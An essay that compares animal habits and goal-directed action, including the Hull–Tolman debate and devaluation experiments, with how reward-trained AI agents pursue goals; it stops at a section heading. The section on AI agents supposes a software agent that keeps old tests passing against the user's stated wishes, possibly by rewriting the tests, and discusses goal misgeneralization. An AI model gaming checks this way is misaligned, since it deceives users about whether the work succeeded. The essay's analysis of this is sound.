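# Animal habits as a model of how trained AI agents pursue goals

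## What is a habit, and why compare trained AI agents to one?

In the psychology of learning, a habit is a response that a situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants what the response produces. The usual example is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets. An experimenter then spoils the pellets for the rat, for instance by making it ill after it eats them, until it stops eating them. Next, the rat goes back to the lever for a session in which pressing delivers nothing. Some rats press much less than before, and psychologists call their pressing goal-directed. Others, typically those with long training, keep pressing even though they would now refuse the pellets, and psychologists call this habitual.

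Some writers describe trained AI agents (programs that act over many steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones) in similar terms. Such an agent might pursue an outcome and find a new route to it when the old one closes. Or it might have a large stock of behaviours that particular situations set off, with nothing in the agent aiming at whatever those behaviours used to bring about. The two kinds of agent may act identically in familiar surroundings but differently when something changes, and psychologists have worked since the 1980s on how to tell them apart in animals. Computer scientists drew on research into animal behaviour when they developed learning by reward, and psychologists later borrowed the resulting algorithms as models of habits and goals (Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*).

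### When is an action goal-directed?

An action is goal-directed if it depends on both the animal's belief that the action causes a certain outcome and the current value of that outcome to the animal. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a book chapter on the theory, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. If an animal presses a lever for food pellets, an experimenter can test the belief criterion by breaking the link between pressing and pellets and checking whether the animal presses less. Testing the desire criterion involves leaving that link alone and making the pellets unwanted, which psychologists call outcome devaluation.

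The second test, sensitivity to value, is not enough by itself, as *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) explains. Conditioned reflexes, such as a dog's salivation at a sound that has regularly come before food, often weaken when the food loses its value. But the dog does not salivate in order to be fed, and such reflexes are insensitive to whether the response does anything to bring about the food.

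A habit is a response that the context triggers regardless of the response's effect or how much the animal currently values that effect. The standard explanation is that the animal has learned a stimulus-response connection, a link from a situation to a response that contains no representation of the outcome.

This definition is awkward because it identifies habits by what they lack. If rats with spoiled pellets behave the same as rats with good ones, habit is only one of many possible causes. Balleine and Dezfouli list confusion, forgetting, and trouble combining a belief about an outcome with the desire for it. An animal in any of these states would be using a faulty goal-directed process, but its behavior would look exactly like habit. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, add that experimenters have only indirect evidence for the stimulus-response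 connections.

The technical sense is also narrower than the everyday one. De Houwer (2019) observes in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* that lay people mean behaviour that is frequent, persistent or automatic, while psychologists include a claim about causes in their definition. *Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016) describes a study in which people recorded once an hour what they were doing. About 43% of their actions were things they did almost daily and usually in the same context. Many of these actions may be habits in the technical sense, but repetition alone does not show that they are. Someone who makes coffee every morning because she wants it, and who would stop if she no longer wanted it, is acting for a goal every time.

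The animal finding is limited in two ways. First, it concerns a particular response in a particular context, and we can infer little from it about the whole animal. The rat that keeps pressing the lever also refuses the pellets, so it has registered their new value even though its pressing hasn't changed. Watson and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice made essentially the same lever press for the same pellet, habitually in one context and in a goal-directed way in another. Second, Balleine and Dezfouli note that the persistence appears only while the experimenter withholds the food. Once each press again delivers a pellet the rat does not want, even extensively trained rats quickly stop, so a habit in this sense is compatible with learning fast from bad results.

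### How training changes an AI agent

A policy is the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. For a program that plays a video game, the policy takes in the picture on the screen and gives each possible move a probability. For a language model, it takes in the text so far and gives each possible next word a probability. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store this mapping. Because the agent chooses at random according to these probabilities, two identical copies in the same situation can act differently.

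In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, a scoring procedure turns the results into a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the agent's weights so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely in similar situations. The reward differs from the outcome, which is the event the action produces. Psychologists often use "reward" for the food an animal receives, which is an outcome in this sense, and the two meanings cause a lot of confusion.

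Suppose a developer trains an agent to repair faulty software, and scores each attempt 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. The outcome is a program that passes, and the reward is the 1. The agent may well see the outcome, since the test results can appear on its screen as text. But it doesn't need to see the reward, which the training program uses to change the agent's weights. When a rat presses a lever for food, the pellet is both the outcome of the press and the reward that strengthens pressing.

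Standard descriptions mislead about whether an agent trained this way pursues the reward. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) quotes Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook definition of reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and adds that the quantity to be maximized expresses what the agent aims to achieve. This is a fair description of the problem the developer sets, but treating it as a description of what the trained agent wants assumes that the agent pursues the reward, which is the point in dispute. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sets out the other reading, in which the reward updates the agent's parameters, and through them its policy, without being a goal of the agent. The mechanics of training support this reading to the extent that the update doesn't require the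 agent to represent the reward, though some agents might come to represent it anyway.

Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of human writing, as Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* Further training then changes the model's weights in one of two ways. The model either learns from examples of the desired behaviour or produces its own outputs, which are scored so that the higher-scoring ones become more likely. The scored version can also run over many steps in a software environment, with a reward that depends on how the whole episode turned out. Schulz and Scheuber match animal experiments to this last setting because what happens to the agent depends on its own actions.

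*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) partly uses these stages to distinguish systems that have a goal from those that don't. It says that a model that only reproduces the distribution of human text has no goal, and usually acquires one through further training on instructions and human feedback. But it counts any system that prefers one outcome over another as having a goal, so a chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. This test is weaker than the psychologists' two conditions. A chess program could favour winning moves purely because training had strengthened them, and keep making them if the aim of the game became to lose, which would make its play a habit by the standard of the lever experiments.

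Engineers call the range of situations an agent meets in training, some common and others rare, the training distribution. A situation unlike those is out of distribution. For example, the software agent might train only on projects with correct tests, then meet one whose tests are years out of date. During training, "make the tests pass" and "make the program work" called for the same actions, so both goals would have earned the same scores. On the new project, they can call for different actions. Spoiling the pellet similarly helps show whether the rat presses from habit or for the food, which look the same as long as the rat wants the food.

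### The argument from animals to AI agents

With these terms the case for the comparison can be set out in steps. Some of them report observations and others are inferences.

1. Some trained animals keep making a response after its outcome has lost its value, provided that the test withholds the outcome. This is an observation.
2. So reinforcement can strengthen a response without storing, in whatever drives that response, what the response is for. This is an inference from behaviour to mechanism.
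3. Training an AI agent by reward also makes more likely whatever the agent did before a high score, and the procedure does not require the agent to represent what earned the score. This is an observation about how the training works, and anyone can check it against the algorithm.
4. So reward can produce a policy in which situations prompt actions and no representation of the outcome plays a part. This is an inference, and it concerns only what is possible.
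5. So a trained agent that meets a new situation may repeat behaviours that once paid, instead of seeking what they paid. This is a prediction about actual agents, and it needs evidence from actual agents.

Most of the disagreement is about how likely trained agents are to act from habit, given that they could. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the view that an advanced AI would be a collection of competing rules of thumb, each active in its own context. They grant that this view is partly inspired by learning from reward without an explicit model of the world, but reply that a network can plan internally even if the procedure that trained it did no planning. They also argue that training on varied tasks should tend to produce planning, because planning is a flexible way to solve many tasks. Their reply seems right, and it means we can't infer that an agent acts from habit just because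 it was trained by simple reinforcement. But it doesn't show that any particular agent plans, and an agent could plan in some situations and act from habit in others.

A second difficulty on the animal side is that the argument assumes that reward builds habits, which Miller and colleagues doubt. In their model, a habit forms through repetition alone. An animal that often takes an action in a situation becomes more likely to take it there again, whatever the results were. If they are right, reward affects habits only indirectly, by making an action more frequent. The closest counterpart in AI training might then be the stage in which a model learns to reproduce examples and its outputs are not scored.

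That stage also creates a complication with no parallel in animals. A language model has been trained on a vast number of descriptions of how people behave, and Schulz and Scheuber argue, in the setting of psychiatric research, that extrapolation from such text is the main rival explanation whenever a model shows a humanlike pattern. The same caution applies to habits. When a language model carries on with a routine that no longer serves any purpose, reward may have strengthened the routine, or the model may be continuing the text as similar texts usually do. The second explanation doesn't apply to agents that learn by trial and error and have never been trained on text, so they are easier to compare with animals.

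### No goal, a different goal, or several

When an agent ignores the intended outcome, it might have no goal, the wrong goal, or several goals that different contexts activate. These explanations are easy to confuse, but only the first matches what psychologists mean by a habit, and it need only apply to the behaviour in question.

A study of cinema-goers shows how hard it is to separate habits from goal-directed actions, even in people. Wood and Rünger report that people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale and they disliked it. When people with the same habit watched music videos in a campus meeting room, they ate little of the stale popcorn. The natural reading is that the cinema triggered the eating regardless of taste. De Houwer suggests that regular popcorn eaters may instead find a film incomplete without popcorn,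 and so put up with the taste for the sake of the whole outing. On this reading they had a goal, and the experimenters had reduced the value of the popcorn's taste but not of the outing. The goal could also depend on the setting, with the cinema activating a wish for the full experience and the meeting room a wish for something nice to eat. De Houwer does not claim that his reading is correct, and he accepts that an appeal to hidden goals becomes irrefutable if nobody ever tests it.

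It is sometimes possible to test whether an apparent habit is really the pursuit of a different goal. In a computer task that De Houwer and his colleagues examined, people pressed keys to produce pictures of fruit, some of which earned points. Making certain fruits worthless had little effect on the pressing, and other researchers had taken this as a sign of habit. But changing the value of the points did alter the pressing, because the players had been pursuing points.

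Suppose a user tells the software agent that the old tests are obsolete and asks for a program that meets a new specification, but the agent keeps editing until the old tests pass. The same three explanations fit this behavior. If the agent has no goal, a failing test triggers editing, much as the lever triggers pressing. The agent would not take an easier way to make the tests pass, because passing them is not its goal. An agent with the wrong goal, passing tests, would take the easier way, and might rewrite the tests themselves. An agent with several goals might try to make tests pass in projects that resemble its training and follow the user's wishes elsewhere, acting flexibly in both. A developer needs to know which explanation is true to predict what the agent will do next.

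AI researchers have names for two of these possibilities. In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike its training. Shard theory is the hypothesis that past reinforcement leaves an agent with many influences on its decisions, each active in certain contexts. Neither implies that the agent lacks goals, so evidence for either is not by itself evidence for habits.

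Like the confused rat, an agent may also have the right goal and fail at it, perhaps because it didn't understand that the tests were obsolete. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent whose goal is intact can still fail consistently because its capability is limited. The paper's evaluation therefore starts with ordinary tests of what the agent can do.

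A single action can also be both habitual and goal-directed. Pérez and Dickinson's *A theory of actions and habits* models lever pressing as the sum of two contributions, one from a goal-directed system that encodes the outcome and one from a habit system that only strengthens the response. On that model, a rat whose food has lost its value may press less but still press a good deal, and whether its pressing is a habit has no yes-or-no answer. An AI agent's behaviour could be mixed in the same way.

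## Does reinforcement teach an animal to expect an outcome or only to respond?

The two systems that Pérez and Dickinson add together come from theories that were once rivals. From the 1930s to the 1950s, American psychologists argued about what a hungry rat learns when it finds food at the end of a maze. They agreed that rats made fewer errors and ran faster with practice, as *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts, but disagreed about why. Clark Hull, at Yale, thought the rat learns to make certain responses to certain stimuli, while Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought it learns what leads to what and runs because it expects food. People now disagree in a similar way about whether a trained AI agent pursues its reward.

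Tolman and Hull both started from the behaviourism of John B. Watson, who explained behaviour through observable stimuli and responses, and both found his version too crude. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) traces how their theories then diverged. Tolman put purpose and expectation at the centre of his theory. Hull kept them out of his basic assumptions because he thought they encouraged psychologists to read human thoughts into animals. To guard against this, he recommended treating the animal as "a completely self-maintaining robot" and asking what its designer would have to build in.

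### Hull's theory of habit strength

Hull's theory, set out in *Principles of Behavior* (1943), centers on habit strength, the capacity of a stimulus to set off a response. Suppose a hungry rat hears a tone, presses a lever and gets food. Eating reduces its hunger, and this reduction strengthens the connection between the tone and the press. Hull called such an event a reinforcement. The connection it strengthens contains no record of the food.

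Hull wanted laws exact enough to calculate from. In the revised form he gave in 1949, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, habit strength H grows with the number of reinforcements N:

H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

The constant a sets the speed of learning. If a were 0.03, ten reinforcements would bring habit strength to 0.50, twenty to 0.75 and fifty to 0.97. Each reinforcement adds less than the one before, and habit strength never quite reaches 1.

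A second formula turns habit into behaviour. Reaction potential E, the tendency to respond at a given moment, is the product of habit strength and drive D, which covers states such as hunger and thirst:

E = D × H

*Kenneth Spence*, a University of Texas at El Paso teaching page about one of Hull's students, treats this multiplication of habit strength by drive as the main idea of Hull's theory. Neither a well-trained rat with no drive nor a starving rat with no habit responds. Hull also assumed that reaction potential must exceed a threshold before the animal responds. With a threshold of 0.2, a rat whose habit strength is 0.25 responds only when its drive is above 0.8, but a rat whose habit strength is close to 1 responds at almost any drive above 0.2. So after long training, a stimulus can set off the response even in an animal that is barely hungry.

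In these formulas, spoiling the food does not change habit strength (H), because H depends on the number of past reinforcements. Reaction potential can fall quickly, but only through drive (D). If the experimenter feeds the rat until it is full, D drops and the rat presses less, as it does less of everything else it does for food. But if the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats one kind of pellet, then waits until it is hungry again, D and H are back to what they were, so the formulas predict that the rat will press as much as before. In a session without pellets, its pressing should decline, since Hull held that unreinforced responses build up inhibition, but it should decline just as fast in a rat whose pellets were not paired with illness.

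By 1949 Hull had expanded the product to five factors:

E = D × V × K × J × H

V rises with the intensity of the stimulus, and J falls the longer the food is delayed. K, which Hull called incentive motivation, rises with the weight of the food. Through K, a change in the outcome can affect behaviour without any change in habit strength. But because K depends on weight, it stays the same when a rat learns to hate the food.

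### Tolman's theory of expectancies

Tolman's *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932) describes learning as discovering how things in the world are connected. A rat learns that turning right at one junction leads to another junction, and that turning left there leads to food. Tolman called this knowledge a "sign-gestalt expectation", and later psychologists usually call it an expectancy. The rat acts on an expectancy when it wants the expected outcome. The expectancy alone does not determine a movement, so the rat can know the way to the food and have no reason to go there.

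If the sick rat instead presses because it expects a particular pellet, and it no longer wants that pellet, it should press less from the start of the next session, without first having to press, receive the pellet and find it disgusting.

In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), Tolman argued that animals combine what they learn into maps of their surroundings. A broad map lets a rat take a shortcut or find the food from a new starting point. A narrow "strip-map" covers only one route and is useless when that route changes. Tolman thought narrow maps resulted from brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too much repetition of the original path, and very strong motivation or frustration.

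Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that readers badly distort this article when they judge it against what came later and treat it as the moment Tolman gave up behaviourism for a psychology of inner representations. The evidence for cognitive maps is also weaker than textbooks suggest. In 1946 Tolman and his colleagues trained rats on one route to food, then tested them on a "sunburst" maze with paths leading off in many directions, and concluded that the rats could work out a shortcut. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* criticises textbooks for leaving out the follow-up studies, which complicated the picture, and notes that some researchers doubt whether mammals form such maps at all. But Tolman's claim about expectancies does not depend on rats having an accurate plan of a room, and an earlier experiment tested that claim more directly.

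### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day. The first group always found food in the goal box at the end of the maze, and the second never did. The third found none for ten days, then found food every day from day 11. All three groups were hungry, according to Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, so differences in hunger cannot explain the results.

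The rats that always got food made steadily fewer errors. The rats that never got food improved only slightly over 17 days, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. The rats first fed on day 11 did about as badly as the unfed rats until then. On day 12, after one meal in the maze, they did as well as the rats fed every day. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports the same result for the following days. Tolman concluded that they had learned the layout during the first ten days but had not used it until food gave them a reason to. He called this latent learning. Ormrod (2008) concludes more broadly that reinforcement may matter less to learning than behaviourists had supposed.

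Before the run on day 12, the always-fed rats had been reinforced with food eleven times and the late-fed rats once. With the same illustrative constant as before, Hull's first formula gives the two groups habit strengths of 0.53 and 0.07. His theory therefore predicts a large gap between them on day 12, but there was none.

A follower of Hull has a fairly good answer, though. The unfed rats did improve a little, so perhaps something other than food was reinforcing them, such as release from the maze. If so, the late-fed rats had been building habits for ten days but lacked incentive. Suppose that at some junction the habit strength was 0.6 for the correct turn and 0.4 for the wrong one. With incentive (K) at 0.1 and the other factors at 1, the two reaction potentials would differ by only 0.02. Hull assumed that reaction potential fluctuates from moment to moment, so the rat would often go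 the wrong way. Food might raise K to 1 and the difference to 0.2, and errors would fall by the next day.

This saves the formula, but only by accepting Tolman's distinction between what an animal has learned and what it currently does. It also doesn't explain how food in the goal box could affect the rat's turn at the first junction, where the rat can't see, smell or taste it. Something in the rat would have to stand in for the food.

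### The fractional anticipatory goal response

Hull's candidate was a small piece of the act of eating. UTEP's *Clark Hull* explains the mechanism, which works roughly as follows:

1. When the rat reaches the food it chews, salivates and swallows. This is the goal response.
2. After several runs, the sights and smells along the route begin to set off parts of that response early. The rat can't eat food that isn't there, but it can salivate or make slight chewing movements. These are fractional anticipatory goal responses.
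3. The movements produce sensations in the rat's muscles and tendons.
4. Those sensations are stimuli like any others, so they can become connected to the next step along the route.
5. That step brings the rat to new sights and smells, which set off the chewing again, and so on until it reaches the food.

An observer would say that the rat expects food and is heading for it, but on Hull's account each event just causes the next. Gondra (2009) found from Hull's manuscripts that he came up with this idea in 1930 to explain the attraction of goals, a theme he took from Gestalt psychology, and not to explain away latent learning.

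Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, called the anticipatory response "the physical basis of expectation, of intent, of purpose, and of guiding ideas". He defined anticipating an event as having part of the response to that event active during the behaviour that leads up to it. He used the same mechanism to explain an experiment in which Otto Tinklepaugh's monkeys solved a problem expecting one kind of food. When Tinklepaugh secretly substituted another kind that they normally accepted, they tended to refuse it. Hull attributed their disappointment to being prepared to eat one food and finding another.

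The mechanism has a serious problem as an explanation of latent learning. The late-fed rats had never eaten in the maze before day 11, so anticipatory chewing could not have become connected to the correct turns during those ten days. After one meal, chewing might begin to occur along the route and make the rats run faster, but it would not favour the correct turn over the wrong one. The anticipatory response can supply the incentive to run, but Hull still needs the habits that the rats had supposedly built up without food to explain how they knew the route.

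This account concedes half of Tolman's point. A rat may prepare differently for dry pellets than for sugar water, so the chain now contains something specific to the outcome, which Hull's first two formulas did not. The chain might even respond to a change in the outcome's value. If the pellets have made the rat ill, the smell of the lever might set off less chewing, and a rat that chews less may press less. That would meet the desire criterion for goal-directed action, but not the belief criterion, because nothing in the chain represents the fact that pressing causes pellets. The chewing is one more stimulus that prompts the press, as the tone did. Hull therefore included expectation in his theory as a mouth movement, but still denied that animals act on what they know about the effects of their actions.

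### Going to a place or making a turn

Tolman and his colleagues tested this in 1946 with a maze shaped like a plus sign. They started rats sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. For some rats the food was always in the same arm, so they had to turn one way from the north and the other way from the south. For others the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. If rats learn responses, the rats that always made the same turn should have learned faster. Instead, the rats that always went to the same place learned much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that heading for a place was the simpler and more primitive disposition.

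Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and McCutchan soon found the opposite. They always started the rats from the same arm and put the food in the same place, so a rat could succeed by learning either the place or the turn. The room was plain apart from a ten-inch reflective disc near the maze. They then moved the disc to the other side of the room. A rat that used it to locate the food should now go to the opposite arm, but most of the rats made their usual turn. Goodman points out that the disc was a poor test of place learning anyway, since a rat can learn to run towards a single object as a simple response. Later experimenters put many objects around the maze and tested the rats by starting them from the opposite arm.

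Over the following decade, some laboratories found that rats learned places and others found that they learned responses, mostly because the experimental conditions differed. Rats learned places faster than turns in a room full of visible landmarks, but learned turns faster in a bare room because they had little to help them tell places apart. Rats tested early in training usually went to the place, while those tested after many more runs usually made the turn. Later studies found that rats learn places faster when runs are 30 seconds apart and turns faster when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart, and that stress favours turns. Frank Restle, who reviewed the early experiments in 1957, concluded that a rat uses whatever relevant cues it has, and that there was "nothing in the nature of a rat" that made it one sort of learner or the other.

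Psychologists paid the question little attention until researchers found that damage to different brain areas disrupts the two sorts of learning. But even a clear result would not have shown whether rats act for outcomes, because the maze experiments tested how rats find their way, not why they go. A rat might run to the place by the window because it has learned to run when it sees the window, and keep running there after the food has made it ill. Another might always turn right because it believes that a right turn gets it food, and stop as soon as it no longer wants the food.

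### Why neither side could win

Each theory could explain the results that favoured the other. Tolman could say that a rat that repeats its turn has a narrow strip-map, and he had already listed repetition and a lack of cues among the causes of such maps. Hull could explain why a rat takes an unfamiliar route to a familiar place. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (1934), he proposed that routes leading to the same goal form a family joined by the anticipatory response, so practice on one route strengthens the others, including those the rat has never taken.

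Hull was open about revising his theory. In 1937 he wrote that a theorist whose deductions fail must ruthlessly change the assumptions until they fit the results, and he admitted that this is circular until the new assumptions predict something nobody has yet observed. Some of his own predictions were risky. His 1934 theory implies that practice should, for a while, increase how often rats enter dead ends that point towards the food. By 1949 he had gone from sixteen postulates to eighteen and had partly dropped one as false. Science ought to work this way, and the problem was mostly that the experiments kept producing results that both theories could accommodate.

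No experiment in the dispute changed only the value of the outcome. When Tolman and Honzik put food in the goal box on day 11, they simultaneously gave the rats information about the food and reinforced their running. Feeding a rat before a test makes one food less attractive but also lowers the rat's drive for every other food. Tinklepaugh's switch showed that monkeys expected a particular food, but not that they had worked because they wanted it. Outcome devaluation, a later method, can distinguish Tolman's theory from Hull's two formulas because it makes one food unappealing without changing how hungry the animal is.

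Hull and Tolman disagree about what a rat learns by pressing a lever for pellets a few hundred times. For Hull, the rat acquires a connection between the sight of the lever and pressing, with a strength set by past reinforcements. It may also acquire a habit of starting to chew near the lever, which prompts it to press, but it does not learn that pressing produces pellets. For Tolman, the rat learns to expect pellets of this kind when it presses this lever, so whether it presses tomorrow depends on whether it wants them.

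## How do experiments tell habits from goal-directed actions?

Hull's and Tolman's theories make different predictions about a rat whose pellets have been spoiled. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) described a way to test them that became the model for most later experiments.

### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them a second type regardless of what they did. They then taught each rat to dislike one of the foods by making the rat ill after it ate that food. For the experimental group, this was the food they had pressed for, and for the control group, it was the other one. Finally, all the rats went back to the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing produced nothing. The experimental group pressed less than the control group.

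The experiment needed a control group because illness alone might make a rat press less. The rat might still feel queasy, or have become wary of the chamber or of food in general. But the control rats had also been ill and come to dislike a food, so these effects should have slowed both groups. The rats in this experiment received the two foods on separate days. A second experiment made the comparison tighter by alternating the foods within each session, so the rats had the same experience of both except that only one depended on pressing.

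During the extinction test, pressing produces no food, so the rat can't learn anything new about pressing and the spoiled food. If pressing still produced that food, even a rat that didn't know what pressing was for would slow down, because something disgusting would follow each press. Without the food, a rat that presses less because the food is spoiled has to combine two things it learned at different times: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is nasty. If Hull's two formulas were right, the two groups would press equally.

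The groups might also have differed because the control rats' aversion to their food was weaker than the other group's. To check this, Adams and Dickinson ran further tests in which the rats could earn food again, and found that the two aversions were about equally strong.

### Training amount and reward schedule

Adams had reported the opposite result in 1980, when spoiling the food had no effect on how much rats pressed in extinction. Both findings could be correct if the effect depends on how a rat learned to press. Later experiments tested whether the amount of training and the rule for delivering food made a difference.

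Adams's 1982 experiments varied the amount of training and became the classic evidence that, after long practice, lever pressing no longer depends on the value of the food. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, summarise the standard view that grew out of this work. In this view, a goal-directed system controls pressing at first, while repetition gradually strengthens stimulus-response connections until the sight of the chamber alone triggers a press.

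In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared two rules for rewarding rats with food for pressing a lever. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after an unpredictable delay, and the next press collects it. Spoiling the food reduced pressing more in the rats trained on a ratio schedule than in those trained on an interval schedule.

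A simple calculation shows how differently pressing faster affects a rat's reward rate on the two schedules. Suppose that each press on the ratio schedule has a 1 in 25 chance of producing food. On the interval schedule, food becomes available an average of 15 seconds after the last reward, and the rat presses at random moments. A rat that presses b times a minute earns an average of b/25 rewards a minute on the ratio schedule. On the interval schedule it earns about 60/(15 + 60/b), because the food takes 15 seconds on average to become available and the rat's next press comes an average of 60/b seconds later.

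| Presses per minute | Rewards per minute, ratio schedule | Rewards per minute, interval schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

A rat that doubles its pressing doubles its food on the ratio schedule, but on the interval schedule, going from 50 presses to 100 earns it only about 4% more. Pérez and Dickinson argue that an animal acts for the outcome to the extent that it experiences a link between how fast it responds and how much it gets. A rat on the interval schedule experiences almost no such link, even though it would get nothing if it stopped pressing. The same idea may explain why long training matters, since a well-practised rat presses at a steady rate and seldom finds out what happens when it presses more or less.

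Reed's *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses* reports six experiments with people that partly support this explanation. Students played an investment game in which each key press invested money in one of two imaginary countries. Reed then told them that one country's currency had collapsed to a thousandth of its value, and let them continue without seeing any returns. The collapse reduced pressing on ratio schedules but had limited effects on interval schedules, except those with short intervals. In the later experiments, it reduced pressing only when returns depended strongly on how fast the students pressed and earlier training had led them to vary their speed, so that they could notice the connection.

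Reed also found that the collapse mostly affected presses within a burst and had less effect on the first press after a pause. He suggests that starting a burst is a habit and continuing it is goal-directed, so a single minute of pressing would contain both. But the link between pressing and reward can't fully explain the difference between schedules. Reed cites work by Garr and colleagues in which rats remained sensitive to devaluation on interval schedules that gave rewards often.

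### Making the action pointless

Hull's anticipatory chewing could let a rat pass the devaluation test without meeting the belief criterion. Contingency degradation tests for that criterion by making the action pointless, usually by giving the animal extra food that requires no action (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*).

Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets until the chance is 5% in every second. Food still follows a press as often as before, so a process that strengthens whatever comes just before food should keep strengthening the press. But the rat no longer gains anything by pressing. If its pressing depends on a belief that pressing produces food, it should press less as it learns that pressing makes no difference, whereas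 a habit should persist.

Unlike an extinction test, giving a rat free pellets involves new learning, because the rat can only discover that the pellets are free by receiving them. A rat that is slow to stop pressing may therefore just be slow to learn. Free food also keeps a rat busy eating, which could reduce pressing even if the rat has no beliefs about what pressing earns. One safeguard is to train two actions for two different foods and then give away only one of the foods. Distraction should reduce both actions about equally, but a rat that knows which action earns which food should mainly give up the action that earns the free one.

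If devaluation and degradation both detect habits, people who persist in one test should tend to persist in the other. Nebe and colleagues checked this by giving the same people six tasks, most with four or five days of training. Two tasks used outcome devaluation and one used contingency degradation. A fourth measured model-free control, which means choosing by stored values instead of computing what each action would lead to. The last two were new and varied how often people made a choice. The researchers found no evidence that the measures overlapped, and none was related to people's reports of their everyday habits.

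Either the tasks measure different things, or they measure each person too unreliably to show a connection. Either way, a person who looks habitual on one test may not on another. In the new tasks, people did develop stronger habits for choices they had made more often. Nebe and colleagues think habits may form without any external reward, as they do in the model by Miller and colleagues.

### Long training often fails to produce habits

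Some rats remain goal-directed after far more training than textbook accounts suggest. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues (2022) studied 47 rats that pressed a lever for alcohol. To devalue the alcohol, the experimenters let the rats drink it freely for 45 minutes before a ten-minute extinction test. Before another test, the same rats drank a weak sugar solution instead. After 50 training sessions, the rats pressed much less following alcohol than following sugar solution. They still did after at least 100 sessions, and the size of the drop had not changed significantly (p = 0.161).

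Sedation might make a rat press less whatever it wants, but a weaker dose of alcohol had a similar effect. The ratio schedule is a more serious limitation, because the rats earned alcohol after three presses on average, which gave them plenty of evidence that pressing produced it. Smeets and colleagues also note that other laboratories have found habits after long training with alcohol, cocaine and nicotine, and suggest that the cues in each experiment may explain the disagreement.

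Habits can appear very early in training when the cue is strong. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the chamber at the start of every trial, giving 13 rats a clear signal to press. The rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but became insensitive within a few more. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports the reverse of the textbook order, in which actions start out goal-directed and become habits with more training. Rats on an interval schedule were insensitive to the devaluation of their food after two and eight sessions but sensitive after 16.

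Some trained animals keep responding for an outcome that has lost its value, but these experiments suggest that repeating an action enough doesn't always turn it into a habit. The schedule and the cues seem to matter at least as much as the number of repetitions.

The evidence that long training makes people insensitive to devaluation is weaker. When de Wit and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2018, they knew of only one published experiment with that result, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Its 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks when certain abstract images appeared. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. In the test afterward, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing as before.

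De Wit and colleagues failed in five experiments to show that extra training has this effect in people. In the first, 74 students avoided mild electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal when a warning appeared on a screen. During training, 36 of them saw each warning twice, and the other 38 saw each one 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the shock machine for one wrist and told the students that they would get no more shocks there. The students who had trained longer were no more likely than the others to keep pressing the pedal that had become useless.

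The second experiment replaced the shocks with a loud noise, and the third used rewards that participants later learned had lost their value. The last two repeated Tricomi's snack task. Every experiment had at least 24 people in each group, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of Tricomi's. The failures suggest that standard devaluation tests are poor at detecting the effects of practice in people. They don't show that people can't form habits, since 33 trials is very little practice compared with years of brushing one's teeth.

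Tests with a time limit have been more successful. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned a different response to each of four stimuli, in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli. People with four days of practice gave the old response by mistake more often than people with one session, but only when they had very little time to prepare.

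Hardwick's experiment shows that practice builds a response that people have to override, but it changed which response was correct rather than the value of the outcome. When Luque and colleagues devalued an outcome, people responded correctly but took longer, and practice increased the delay when they were under time pressure. If people can override a habit given a moment to think, the snack task may miss it, because participants press at their own pace.

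### A habit or a failed devaluation?

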